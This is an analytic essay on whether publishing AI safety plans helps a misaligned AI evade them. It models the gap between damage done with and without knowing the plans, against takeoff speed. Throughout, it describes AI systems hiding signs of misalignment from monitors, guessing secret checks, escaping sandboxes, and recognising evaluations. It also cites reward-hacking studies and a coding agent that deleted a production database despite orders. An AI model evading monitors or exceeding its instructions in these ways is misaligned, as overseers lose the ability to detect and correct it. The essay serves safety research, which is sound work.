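# Fast or slow takeoff, and the gap between AI that could exploit safety plans and AI that needs no such help to do serious damage

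## What is the dispute about?

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing unintended harm. They publish most of their ideas openly, in papers and on internet forums, and AI companies train their systems on text from the internet. In late 2022, Peter S. Park, an AI safety researcher, argued that this was a mistake, because an AI system could learn from its training text how people planned to catch or correct it. A commenter called Jay answered that the knowledge would hardly matter, because an AI able to do serious damage with the plans could almost certainly do it without them. Park replied that this argument often assumes AI will become powerful very fast. Their brief exchange on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, ended without agreement.

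An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues objectives that its developers did not intend (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is therefore separate from capability, and a weak chatbot can be misaligned as well as a powerful one. A *safety plan* is a method for detecting, preventing or correcting misaligned behaviour, including the signs that its designers look for. Safety plans matter even when developers fail to align a system, because good enough safety measures might still keep it under control, as Uuk and colleagues note. Those measures would seem to lose the most effectiveness if the system knew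 about them in advance.

### Two posts about published plans

In his first post, Park said he expected the company building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks) to train it on as much text as it could get, probably the whole internet and perhaps private Google Docs. He argued that researchers should therefore treat any safety work that could end up in the training data as compromised.

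In Park's schematic example, the plan is to shut the AI down and retrain it if it shows "Sign X" of misalignment. Sign X could be a feature of the system's output, of its internal weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or of the environment it has altered. A misaligned AI that knows the plan can hide Sign X, so the researchers see nothing wrong. Park thought a published plan could even do more harm than good if it impressed companies enough that they relied on it and the AI had read it too.

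Park put at least 80% on the claim that posting a safety plan reduces its value, but called himself highly uncertain about how much. He backed the claim with an argument from game theory about the value of secrecy, and he wanted sensitive research kept off the internet. His critics thought that keeping it offline would do the field far too much harm.

On 4 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Park (2022) reported a quick test of the chatbot in *AI can exploit safety plans posted on the Internet*. When asked, ChatGPT listed AI safety plans and ways an AI agent might exploit them. It gave a similar list for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and produced deception strategies tailored to particular safety researchers. Park took these answers as support for his earlier prediction that AI systems would be able to find safety plans online and use them. ChatGPT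 was far from AGI but could already write a passable analysis of how to get around the people studying it.

The ChatGPT results were weak evidence on the disputed point, because critics of the first post had mostly not denied that future systems would know the plans. A commenter called harfe made this complaint on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and another, ChristianKl, objected that the results did not address any of the central points of disagreement. These objections were reasonable, since a list of exploits shows that a model can write about exploits, but not that any of them would work or that a system using them would get further than one that had never read them. Park partly conceded, replying that the commenters probably agreed that publication loses some secrecy but disagreed with him about the size of the loss. He still thought that ChatGPT should make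 people take that loss more seriously.

### Jay's three conditions

Jay, commenting on the EA Forum copy of the follow-up, was also puzzled about why ChatGPT's answers should change anyone's mind. He set out what would have to be true of an AI for published plans to be a threat:

1. It is misaligned.
2. It can do significant damage if it has the safety plans.
3. It cannot do a similar amount of damage without them.

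The worry depends on all three conditions. An AI with no harmful aim has no use for an exploit, and ChristianKl added that knowing the plans might even help a system that wanted to be aligned. An AI that fails the second condition is too weak to do much with what it has read. People tend to forget the third condition, that the AI could not have done the same damage without the plans. If it could have, publishing them made no difference to the outcome, even if the AI used them. Jay was in effect asking about the *marginal risk* of a forum post. Risk analysts apply the same test to the release of AI models, and Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

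The second and third conditions each pick out a level of ability. The *plan-aided threshold* is the lowest ability at which a misaligned AI could do damage of a stated severity if it knew the safety plans. The *unaided threshold* is the lowest ability at which it could do the same damage without knowing them. Write P(s) and U(s) for the two thresholds at severity s. A misaligned AI of ability a then meets both of Jay's conditions only when

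P(s) ≤ a < U(s).

The range of ability between the two thresholds is *the gap*. It cannot be negative, because a system can always ignore what it has read, but it can be zero. (Treating ability as a single line is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues call present capabilities "jagged", with systems that excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones.)

Jay thought the gap between the second and third conditions was "very narrow". Here "narrow" means small and doesn't refer to *narrow AI*, the usual term for a system built for one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. Jay and Park both had in mind general systems that might rival people at all kinds of tasks.

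Jay did not explain why the gap would be narrow, saying only that he expected almost any misaligned AI that could do significant damage with the plans to be able to do it without them. The reasoning is easy to fill in. To exploit the Sign X plan, a system must recognise that the plan applies to it, work out what would trigger a shutdown, behave well while people are checking, and then be able to do something harmful. A system that can do all of that could probably guess, without seeing the list, that people were looking for signs of misalignment and roughly which signs. Doing the damage also takes skills such as hacking or persuasion, which a system would not learn from a plan for monitoring AI.

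This is plausible for a generic plan and less so for a specific one. An AI could easily guess that somebody is watching, but it would have more trouble guessing exactly which statistic they compute from the model's weights. A leaked plan might then help it avoid a mistake that it would otherwise make despite its cleverness. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the plans. Another LessWrong commenter, the gears to ascension, held that AI has to be safe even when it knows about the security measures. If a plan fully met this standard, knowing it would give an AI no advantage, so the gap for that plan would be zero.

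In his first post, Park had already considered a stronger form of Jay's objection, that an AI able to use the plans would almost certainly succeed with or without them. He also listed a variant, that such an AI would get the plans even if nobody had posted them. The variant is easy to confuse with Jay's claim, but it does not depend on the gap being narrow. On that view, keeping the plans off the internet would be futile even if they would help the AI a great deal.

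### Park's reply and the meaning of takeoff

Park told Jay that he was uncertain whether the gap would be narrow. He wrote that the argument for a narrow gap "often assumes fast takeoff", but he saw a strong empirical case that takeoff would be slow, constrained by scaling. If takeoff is slow, the gap might be wider than one would think.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Scaling* means improving AI by using more compute, more data and larger models, and *compute* is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and do experiments. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between these inputs and a model's performance. If most progress comes from scaling, each large improvement needs more chips, electricity and data centers, and an AI could not leap ahead overnight just by rewriting its own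 code. Here Park relied on the writer Jacob Cannell, who had argued that the human brain is already nearly as efficient as it can be, so most further gains must come from size.

The terms "fast" and "slow" have caused a lot of confusion in this debate. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* compares two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by duration, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval, and Bostrom's definition could easily class it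 as moderate. AI Impacts also checked how often output had broken the general pattern behind Christiano's definition by doubling in n years before it had ever doubled in 4n years. They found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, a period for which records are sparse.

People also confuse speed with smoothness. Teaching material from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains that a fast takeoff can be continuous if the rapid progress follows a predictable pattern, and that a slow one can contain surprising jumps. The LessWrong essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that many people say "slow" when they mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because AI systems help build better AI systems throughout.

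A *fast takeoff* lasts hours to months, with little warning from weaker systems. In a *slow takeoff*, weaker systems change the world first, though the whole takeoff can still take only a few years. *Continuous progress* is a separate idea and means progress without large jumps between successive systems, whatever its speed.

The Cannell passage that Park quoted in his first post argues against a takeoff of "hours or days", which is more extreme than the takeoff Park needed to rule out. Even if AI cannot go from human level to vastly superhuman in a weekend, it might still do so in six months. Most people would consider that fast, and it would give researchers little time to change course.

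Park's reason for caring about takeoff speed is clearer in an earlier reply to a critic on LessWrong. He doubted that anyone could predict when an AI would become dangerous, or that any particular safety plan would work. He therefore pictured researchers trying one plan after another, each time noticing signs of failure early enough to shut the system down, until a plan succeeded. He thought secrecy could be decisive if takeoff was slow enough to allow these repeated attempts. This would require AI systems in the gap, strong enough to benefit from knowing the plans but weak enough for people to stop. His critic reckoned that in cases where humanity was already fairly doomed, secrecy would increase a tiny chance of success by only a tenth (from epsilon to 1.1 times epsilon).

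However, Park answered Jay's claim about ability with a point about speed, and it is not obvious that this addresses the claim. Park put his answer tentatively. He wrote that slow takeoff "suggests" a gap that "might" be larger, and he called the gap's width "a scientific question that we should continue to probe".

### How much damage?

Both thresholds depend on what counts as "damage", which neither Jay nor Park defined. Jay wrote of "significant" damage and of a "similar amount" without the plans, but neither man gave a number or an example.

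Lawmakers have had to define serious damage more precisely. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

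*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases in which people lose control of an AI into three degrees, based on severity (how many people are harmed, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it, but perhaps only at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction. The playbook draws the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of national risks.

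"Significant damage" could mean anything from relatively limited harm to human extinction. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but could estimate a dollar cost for only 12. Those estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Significant damage could also be much smaller than any of these. The estimates are rough, and the study uses the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so it does not really measure persistence separately.

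AI can already cause damage at the low end of the severity scale without exploiting safety plans. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. At the high end, an AI would probably have to stay undetected for a long time to cause a permanent catastrophe, or keep going while people tried hard to stop it, and knowing their plans should help with both. But an AI close to being able to do this might be so capable in general that the plans would add little. It is hard to say by reasoning alone which consideration matters more, and the answer may differ between $1 billion in damage and extinction, so Jay could be right about one severity and Park about another.

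## Should the gap be measured in ability or in time?

Fix the severity at, say, $1 billion in damage, and write P and U for the plan-aided and unaided thresholds at that severity. The *width* of the gap is the difference between them:

w = U − P.

Jay's claim was about w. Takeoff speed, which Park brought up in reply, matters only if one asks how long the leading AI systems will spend between P and U. If their ability rises at a constant rate v, the *duration* of the gap is

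T = w / v.

If the rate changes along the way, T is the time it takes for progress to add up to w. Counting time from the day the leading systems reach P,

∫ v(t) dt = w, integrated from 0 to T.

Doubling the speed of progress, v, halves the time between the two thresholds, T, but doesn't move either threshold. A slow takeoff alone therefore doesn't refute Jay. An AI that can exploit the plans may need only slightly more ability to manage without them, whether that improvement takes a week or two years. A fast takeoff doesn't prove Jay right either, because AI could cross a wide gap in a month. A system that developers stopped partway across would still need the plans to do serious damage.

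Forecasters already separate distance from speed in this way. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms, and guessed that it was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000). If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, this would take eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully raised the estimate to about 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy lowered it to about five. All three estimates used the same distance of four orders of magnitude, though Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible.

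Width and speed can still have a common cause. Davidson found that if general AI is easier to develop than expected, the distance is probably shorter and the speed higher, partly because the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips, so developers could increase it quickly. Jay's gap might be similar. If a little extra compute adds a lot of dangerous ability, AI will need little extra compute to get from P to U, and takeoff will probably be fast too. Park could defend his inference from slow takeoff to a wider gap this way, but he doesn't mention any such link in his comment, and even with the link, takeoff speed would be only indirect evidence about w.

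How long the gap lasts also depends on the level of ability at which it lies. An AI might be able to do $1 billion in damage well before takeoff begins, in which case the duration of that gap would depend on the rate of progress before takeoff. The gap for human extinction probably lies at a much higher level of ability, and AI might cross it during the fastest part of a takeoff that was slow on average.

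### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at about 162. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Nobody has measured w on this scale or any other, so the two widths in the table are illustrative.

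| Assumed width | Duration at 14 points a year | Duration at 28 points a year | Leading systems inside the gap, at 5 points a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 12 months | 6 months | about 3 |
| 3 points | 2.6 months | 1.3 months | 0 or 1 |

The faster rate is realistic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If those multiples applied to the ECI, leading systems would cross a 14-point gap in four to nine months. If the rate doubled only when they were halfway across, the first half would take six months and the second three.

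METR's own measure of ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. Horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure the gap in doublings:

w = log₂(U / P).

Suppose an AI could do serious damage with the safety plans once it could handle 10-hour tasks, and without them once it could handle 80-hour tasks. That eightfold gap is three doublings in task length. The gap would last a year if task length doubled every four months, and six months if it doubled every two.

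An eightfold gap in time horizon could be a small difference in ability or a large one, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

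The gap's duration is easier to estimate than its thresholds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so an estimate of 12 months for the eightfold gap would change by about a month at most. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or 40% of the gap's width, so it would be hard to tell whether a particular system was in the gap. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that might affect the doubling time too.

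Measurement error would be an even bigger problem for a narrow gap on the ECI. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than twice as wide as a 3-point gap. A company could have a system in that gap and not know it. Better tests would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

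Calling the gap "narrow" is also a problem because equal distances on the ECI need not be equal differences in the ability to do harm. Stretching the top half of the scale might double w without changing the order of the models. The dates on which leading systems passed P and U would stay the same, as would the number of systems released in between. Duration and the number of systems are therefore more reliable measures than width, even though Jay's claim was about ability. But his statement that "almost any" misaligned AI able to use the plans could do without them is arguably a claim about how many systems fall in the gap.

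### How many systems land in the gap?

AI companies release one system after another, and ability jumps a little each time. If each leading system is s points better than the last, the number that land in the gap is about

n = w / s.

With a width of 14 points and steps of 5, n is 2.8. (Five points is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6.) Either two or three systems land in the gap, depending on how far below P the last weaker system was. When the steps are larger than the gap, n is the chance that any system lands in it. For a 3-point gap and 5-point steps, this is 60%, assuming the releases fall at random relative to P. The other 40% of the time, one leading system is too weak to do the damage even with the plans, and the next can do it without them. Jay's three conditions would then never all hold for any leading system.

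Step size is where takeoff speed comes back in. If the time between leading systems is Δ, each step is s = vΔ, so

n = w / (vΔ) = T / Δ.

If progress becomes twice as fast and companies keep the same release schedule, each system improves on the last by twice as much, and half as many systems land in the gap. If companies also release systems twice as often, the same number land in the gap, but developers have half as long to study each one. A fast takeoff makes skipping the gap more likely only if the steps between systems also get larger, so Park would need evidence about the size of those steps as well as the speed of progress.

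The ECI record gives some idea of the size of past steps. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a new high between September 2024 and June 2026, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The average step was 2.2 points. If every step had been that size, a 14-point gap would have contained six or seven of these models, and a 3-point gap at least one. But the steps were uneven. The largest, from o1-mini to o1, was 6.0 points, which is still far too small to skip a 14-point gap. A 3-point gap placed at random in this range would have had about a one-in-seven chance of containing none of the 13 models.

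These figures combine several companies' releases, and each company learns most from its own systems. One company may make larger jumps between releases than the industry as a whole, so it might have no system of its own to study in the gap, even if a competitor has two or three.

### Why the thresholds move

P and U depend on the kind of damage as well as its severity. A general score can hide large differences between skills, as Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Attacking computer networks takes different skills from manipulating officials or designing a pathogen, so an AI could be past U for the first kind of damage and still below P for the others.

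Companies' danger thresholds also apply to particular kinds of harm. OpenAI says Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Such a threshold doesn't determine where P and U lie, because the damage an AI could do also depends on which defences it would have to get past and whether it knows about them.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a system can do long, messy work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from staff at the organisation behind the ECI. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. An AI might need a much higher score to cause serious damage than a list of the necessary skills would suggest.

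How a defence moves the two thresholds depends on whether it relies on secrecy. Suppose a company adds a secret check that catches misaligned systems only if they don't know about it. A system now needs more ability to do damage without the plans, so U rises, but P stays the same and the gap widens. A check that works even on a system that knows every detail raises both thresholds. A wide gap can therefore be a sign of good secret defences. If the company published the secret check, the ability needed to do the damage would drop by w, from U to P.

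Generous access lowers both thresholds, whereas defences raise them, because an AI that has passwords, an internet connection and permission to run code needs less skill to do harm than one that can only answer questions. Running more copies also lowers both thresholds. Davidson made a similar point about automation, that AI can take over a share of the economy's work only if it is good enough at the tasks and there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed. A single user can already run many agents at once. Writers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, often had 20 to 50 agents working in parallel under one main Astra agent. Fifty copies could also test many guesses about a hidden check, which might bring U closer to P, unless the first wrong guess gave them away.

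When the thresholds themselves move, the duration depends on how fast AI gains on them. If P and U both rise by m points a year,

T = w / (v − m).

The same rate of AI progress can take very different lengths of time to cross the same initial gap, depending on how the thresholds move. If the gap is 14 points and AI progresses by 14 points a year, the leading systems cross it in 12 months when the thresholds stay fixed. If better defences raise both thresholds by 4 points a year, the crossing takes about 17 months. If companies instead keep giving AI more access, and the thresholds fall by 4 points a year, it takes about nine months. If defences improve as fast as AI does, the leading systems never reach U.

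### What a longer gap allows and what it exposes

Suppose each of the repeated attempts Park wanted researchers to have takes three months. A 12-month gap would allow four attempts and a 6-month gap would allow two, but at the current rate a 3-point gap would close before the first attempt ended. Researchers also need systems to study, so they would learn less in a year when only one leading system falls in the gap than in a year when six do.

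However, researchers might learn less in the gap than they hope, because a quiet year could mean either that the safety plan works or that the AI has got around it. Systems below P are safer to learn from, because they can't do serious damage even if they know the plans. A slow takeoff gives researchers longer to study these systems, whatever the value of w. If w were zero, slow progress would still give useful warning, but publishing the plans would add nothing to the danger. Park had good reason to say that slow progress leaves more time for trial and error, but it doesn't follow that secrecy makes much difference during that time.

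The same extra months also expose people to more systems that could benefit from knowing the plans. The duration understates this exposure because it covers only the leading systems. The 14 points between 148 and 162 on the ECI serve here only as an example. Leading systems crossed this range in ten months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By mid-August 2026, Epoch AI listed 50 models in the range, but only seven of them had set a record on release. Nineteen came out after Claude Fable 5 had passed the top of the range. If Jay's gap had covered this range, any of those nineteen models that was misaligned could still have benefited from the plans, given the access and copies it needed. But by then a misaligned leading system could have done the same damage unaided, so keeping the plans secret would have removed only part of the danger.

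A longer gap could favour either secrecy or openness. More systems could exploit a published plan over a year than over a month, but researchers who discuss their plans openly would also have a year to find and fix the weaknesses. Jay's main worry about secrecy was that it would slow this work.

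## What would an AI gain from knowing the safety plans?

The width of the gap between P and U depends on how far knowledge can make up for an AI's lack of ability. Park thought knowing the plans could help an AI a great deal, and argued this mainly from game theory.

### What a secret is worth

Park treated researchers and a misaligned AI as opponents in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In some of these games, such as chess, the best strategy works even if the opponent knows it, but in others any fixed choice loses to an opponent who can predict it. In matching pennies, for example, each player turns a coin to heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random and hides the result wins half the time, however clever the opponent is, but always loses if the opponent knows the choice.

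Now suppose a misaligned AI shows two signs of misalignment, A and B. Researchers have time to check only one, and the AI can hide only one. They catch it if they check the sign it hasn't hidden. If they check A with probability p, and the AI hides A with probability q and B otherwise, their chance of catching it is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

When p is 1/2, this equals 1/2 whatever the AI does. If they always check A and the AI knows it, the AI hides A and they never catch it.

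This supports less secrecy than Park wanted. The researchers could announce that they toss a coin to choose between A and B, and the AI would still escape only half the time, as long as they hid the result of each toss. The same holds for zero-sum games in general, because the best random strategy guarantees its average result even against an opponent who knows the probabilities. Cryptographers similarly publish an encryption method and keep the key secret. Researchers could often publish a monitoring method and keep secret which checks they will run on which system.

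A larger version of the game shows where the gap comes from. Suppose there are ten possible signs, researchers secretly pick one at random to check, and an AI's ability is the number of signs it can hide at once.

| Signs the AI can hide | Chance of escape if it knows which sign they will check | Chance of escape if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 90% |
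| 10 | 100% | 100% |

P is one sign. If doing the damage requires at least an even chance of escape, U is five and the gap is four signs. If the AI needs a 90% chance, U is nine and the gap is eight. Checking three signs raises both thresholds. An AI that knows which three will be checked must be able to hide all of them, so P is three. For at least an even chance, an AI that doesn't know must be able to hide nine, since hiding eight gives it only a 47% chance. U is therefore nine, and the gap is six. If researchers check all ten signs, both thresholds are ten and the gap disappears. The safest plan in this example therefore needs no secrecy, but it takes ten times as much checking as a plan that checks only one sign.

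Real signs are less clear-cut, and an AI might not know what the ten signs are. Jay could also accept the example and still think the gap is narrow, because an AI that can hack well enough to do serious damage might already be able to hide all ten.

### Which plans depend on secrecy?

Park anticipated the objection that a plan that needs secrecy is a bad plan. He agreed that researchers should look for plans that work whatever the opponent does, but he expected much of the achievable benefit to come from plans that rely on randomness and secrecy.

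Secrecy matters most when a plan relies on detecting misbehavior, as with a surprise test or a hidden monitor. In his reply to Jay, Park singled out monitoring as an area where secrecy may provide much of a plan's value. Plans that limit what an AI can do depend much less on secrecy. If two people must each approve a bank transfer with their own key, an AI that reads the rule still has neither key. Training that really gives an AI harmless aims also works if the AI knows about it, because an AI with such aims has no reason to resist.

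Some plans are harder to classify. Park worried that information about a sandbox's security could help an AI escape from the sandbox (an isolated environment for running an AI). He also thought that an AI that had already acquired harmful aims during training could protect them better if it knew the training plan. This knowledge helps the AI because the sandbox has a flaw or the training comes too late. Publishing the plan might let an outside researcher find the weakness first, but that helps only if somebody looks and the company then fixes it.

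Park also gave a historical example of knowledge making up for a lack of ability. He called General Douglas MacArthur incompetent, but pointed out that MacArthur still defeated Japan in the Second World War with the help of codebreakers who read Japanese plans. If knowing the enemy's plans could make up for that much incompetence, the gap might be wide. But the United States also had far more ships and aircraft than Japan in the later years of the war, so it's hard to tell how much the codebreaking contributed.

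### Could an AI find out anyway?

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) lists what a misaligned AI would need to know to deceive its overseers. It would need to know that its aims differ from theirs, that they would probably shut it down if they found out, and what behaviour they consider good. It would also need to tell tests from real use and understand roughly how researchers might inspect its internal states. The essay concedes that an AI could in principle work out most of this from the internet, but argues that it couldn't from a small or irrelevant body of text. The inspection techniques would probably be the hardest to guess.

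There is some evidence on whether AI systems can recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

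Keeping the existence of tests secret therefore probably does little good now. But a model that suspects a test nearly every time isn't necessarily good at recognising one, since it may be just as suspicious in ordinary use. A model can also suspect a test without knowing what it measures. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, says that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. It's also unclear from the 96% figure whether the model learned to expect tests from published safety research or would have worked it out anyway.

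An AI might also steal the plans. Write F for the ability it needs to find them out, whether by theft or by reasoning. Secrecy then protects people only from systems whose ability a satisfies

P ≤ a < min(F, U).

If F is below P, no system fits this description. F may be low because safety researchers now use AI in their own work. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, an AI safety lab, writes that he and his colleagues spend about an hour on very detailed plans for Claude Fable to carry out. A safety plan kept off the internet could therefore still pass through an AI system. Companies can limit this exposure by keeping such conversations out of later training data, but then they have to protect the conversations as well as the documents.

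### Does writing about safety make AI misaligned?

Safety writing could make an AI more dangerous by teaching it how people plan to catch it, which is what Park worried about, or by describing AI systems that misbehave and so making it more inclined to misbehave itself. Only the first effect determines the width of the gap. The second changes how likely an AI is to be misaligned, and researchers have studied it more directly.

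*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, early 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task while violating its intent. The researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set claimed that Claude often does this, and the other claimed that it never does. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. One of the five models showed no increase.

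The model was trained on a large set of documents about a reward-hacking Claude, totalling 150 million tokens (about 112 million words), though most of the change happened within the first 59 million. Realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removed the increases in the worst behaviours, apart from a slight rise in deceptive reasoning under one method. Smaller effects on milder behaviour sometimes remained.

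In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. Some scenarios matched situations in documents the researchers had invented for the training text, and others came from textbooks that those documents did not cover.

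| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seemed to make the models more misaligned, since removing it helped. But adding documents about misaligned AI had only a modest effect on the scenarios that matched them and none on the others. After post-training, the model trained on those documents was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding documents about aligned AI helped far more than removing text did, and many of those documents described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Discussing misalignment therefore isn't harmful in itself, and removing all safety writing could take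 away useful examples.

These models had 6.9 billion parameters and were far less capable than the leading systems, and choosing an option in a short scenario is very different from carrying out a plan. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* predicts that post-training will matter more to an AI's values as companies spend a larger share of their compute on it. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, whose title refers to the idea that a prediction can help make itself true, objects to widely shared social media posts that treated a later Anthropic study as proof that writing about misaligned AI is the root of misalignment. The experiments by Hu and Tice don't support so strong a claim.

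Neither experiment tested whether a model that knew a particular safety plan could do more damage than one that didn't. To measure that, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, show one of them the plan, and compare how often the same audit catches each. Repeating this with models of different ability would give a rough estimate of the gap for that plan. Until then, the results on misaligned choices can't settle the dispute between Park and Jay. Better post-training might remove a bad tendency and leave the knowledge intact. Tice and colleagues suggest it may still be worth filtering out detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning, because they could help a model infer when someone is watching.

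### Could developers filter the plans out?

Researchers could keep publishing safety plans for each other if developers removed those plans from the training data. The 2023 essay proposed removing the main alignment forums and machine-learning preprints, with a guess that this would cover about 80% of the relevant material. One objection was that an AI without this text would be less useful for safety research. The essay's answer was that developers could first check a model for misalignment and then train it on the research. The essay also proposed withholding the exact test protocols even from trusted AI assistants.

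Rathi (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering works better as models get larger, which is encouraging because the worry is about future, more capable systems. But Park pointed out in a later comment that filters miss copies, summaries and discussions of a plan elsewhere. It's much easier to keep a document out of the training data if nobody has published it.

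An AI with a search tool can also read material at run time that was not in its training data. In an experiment on biological threats, researchers filtered the relevant text from the training data of several models. The models resisted extensive later attempts to teach them the material, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Changing a model's tendencies may take tens of millions of words, but a model that can search the web may need only one page to learn a plan. Filtering would therefore have to cover search results as well as training data.

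### When is it worth publishing?

Park and Jay agreed that publication has both a cost and a benefit. Park described the underlying question as whether the extra safety plans that come from working together online outweigh the loss of secrecy. Suppose everyone cares only about the chance of serious damage. Publishing a plan then makes sense if

b > g × k.

Here b is how much publication lowers the chance of damage by improving safety research. The chance that a misaligned AI ends up in the gap and does the damage if it knows the plan is g, and k is the chance that such an AI would know the plan only because someone published it. (This treats the two chances as independent.)

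The width of the gap affects the loss through g. When the gap is narrower than the typical step between systems, halving its width roughly halves the loss. For illustration, suppose publication lowers the chance of damage by 2 percentage points and k is 50%. The break-even value of g is then 4%. Researchers should publish if g is 1%, because the loss is 0.5 points, but keep the plan secret if g is 10%, because the loss is 5 points. Jay could therefore accept that an AI would read the plans and still favour publishing them if he thought g was small enough.

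Jay expected b to be large. He thought keeping plans offline would probably make the field drastically less effective, because researchers would find it harder to coordinate and recruit. Park admitted that he had become interested in AI safety through the same forums, but he thought people overrated the internet's contribution to innovation. He cited the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economy-wide productivity is poor evidence about a small, scattered field whose members often meet online.

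Park's model for fast research under secrecy was the Manhattan Project. A government recruited that project's scientists and brought them together at secure sites, but AI safety researchers have nothing comparable. Park acknowledged that a similar effort would be hard to organise, but gave it at least a 5% chance of reducing existential risk by more per dollar than any other effective altruist project so far, apart from building up the field.

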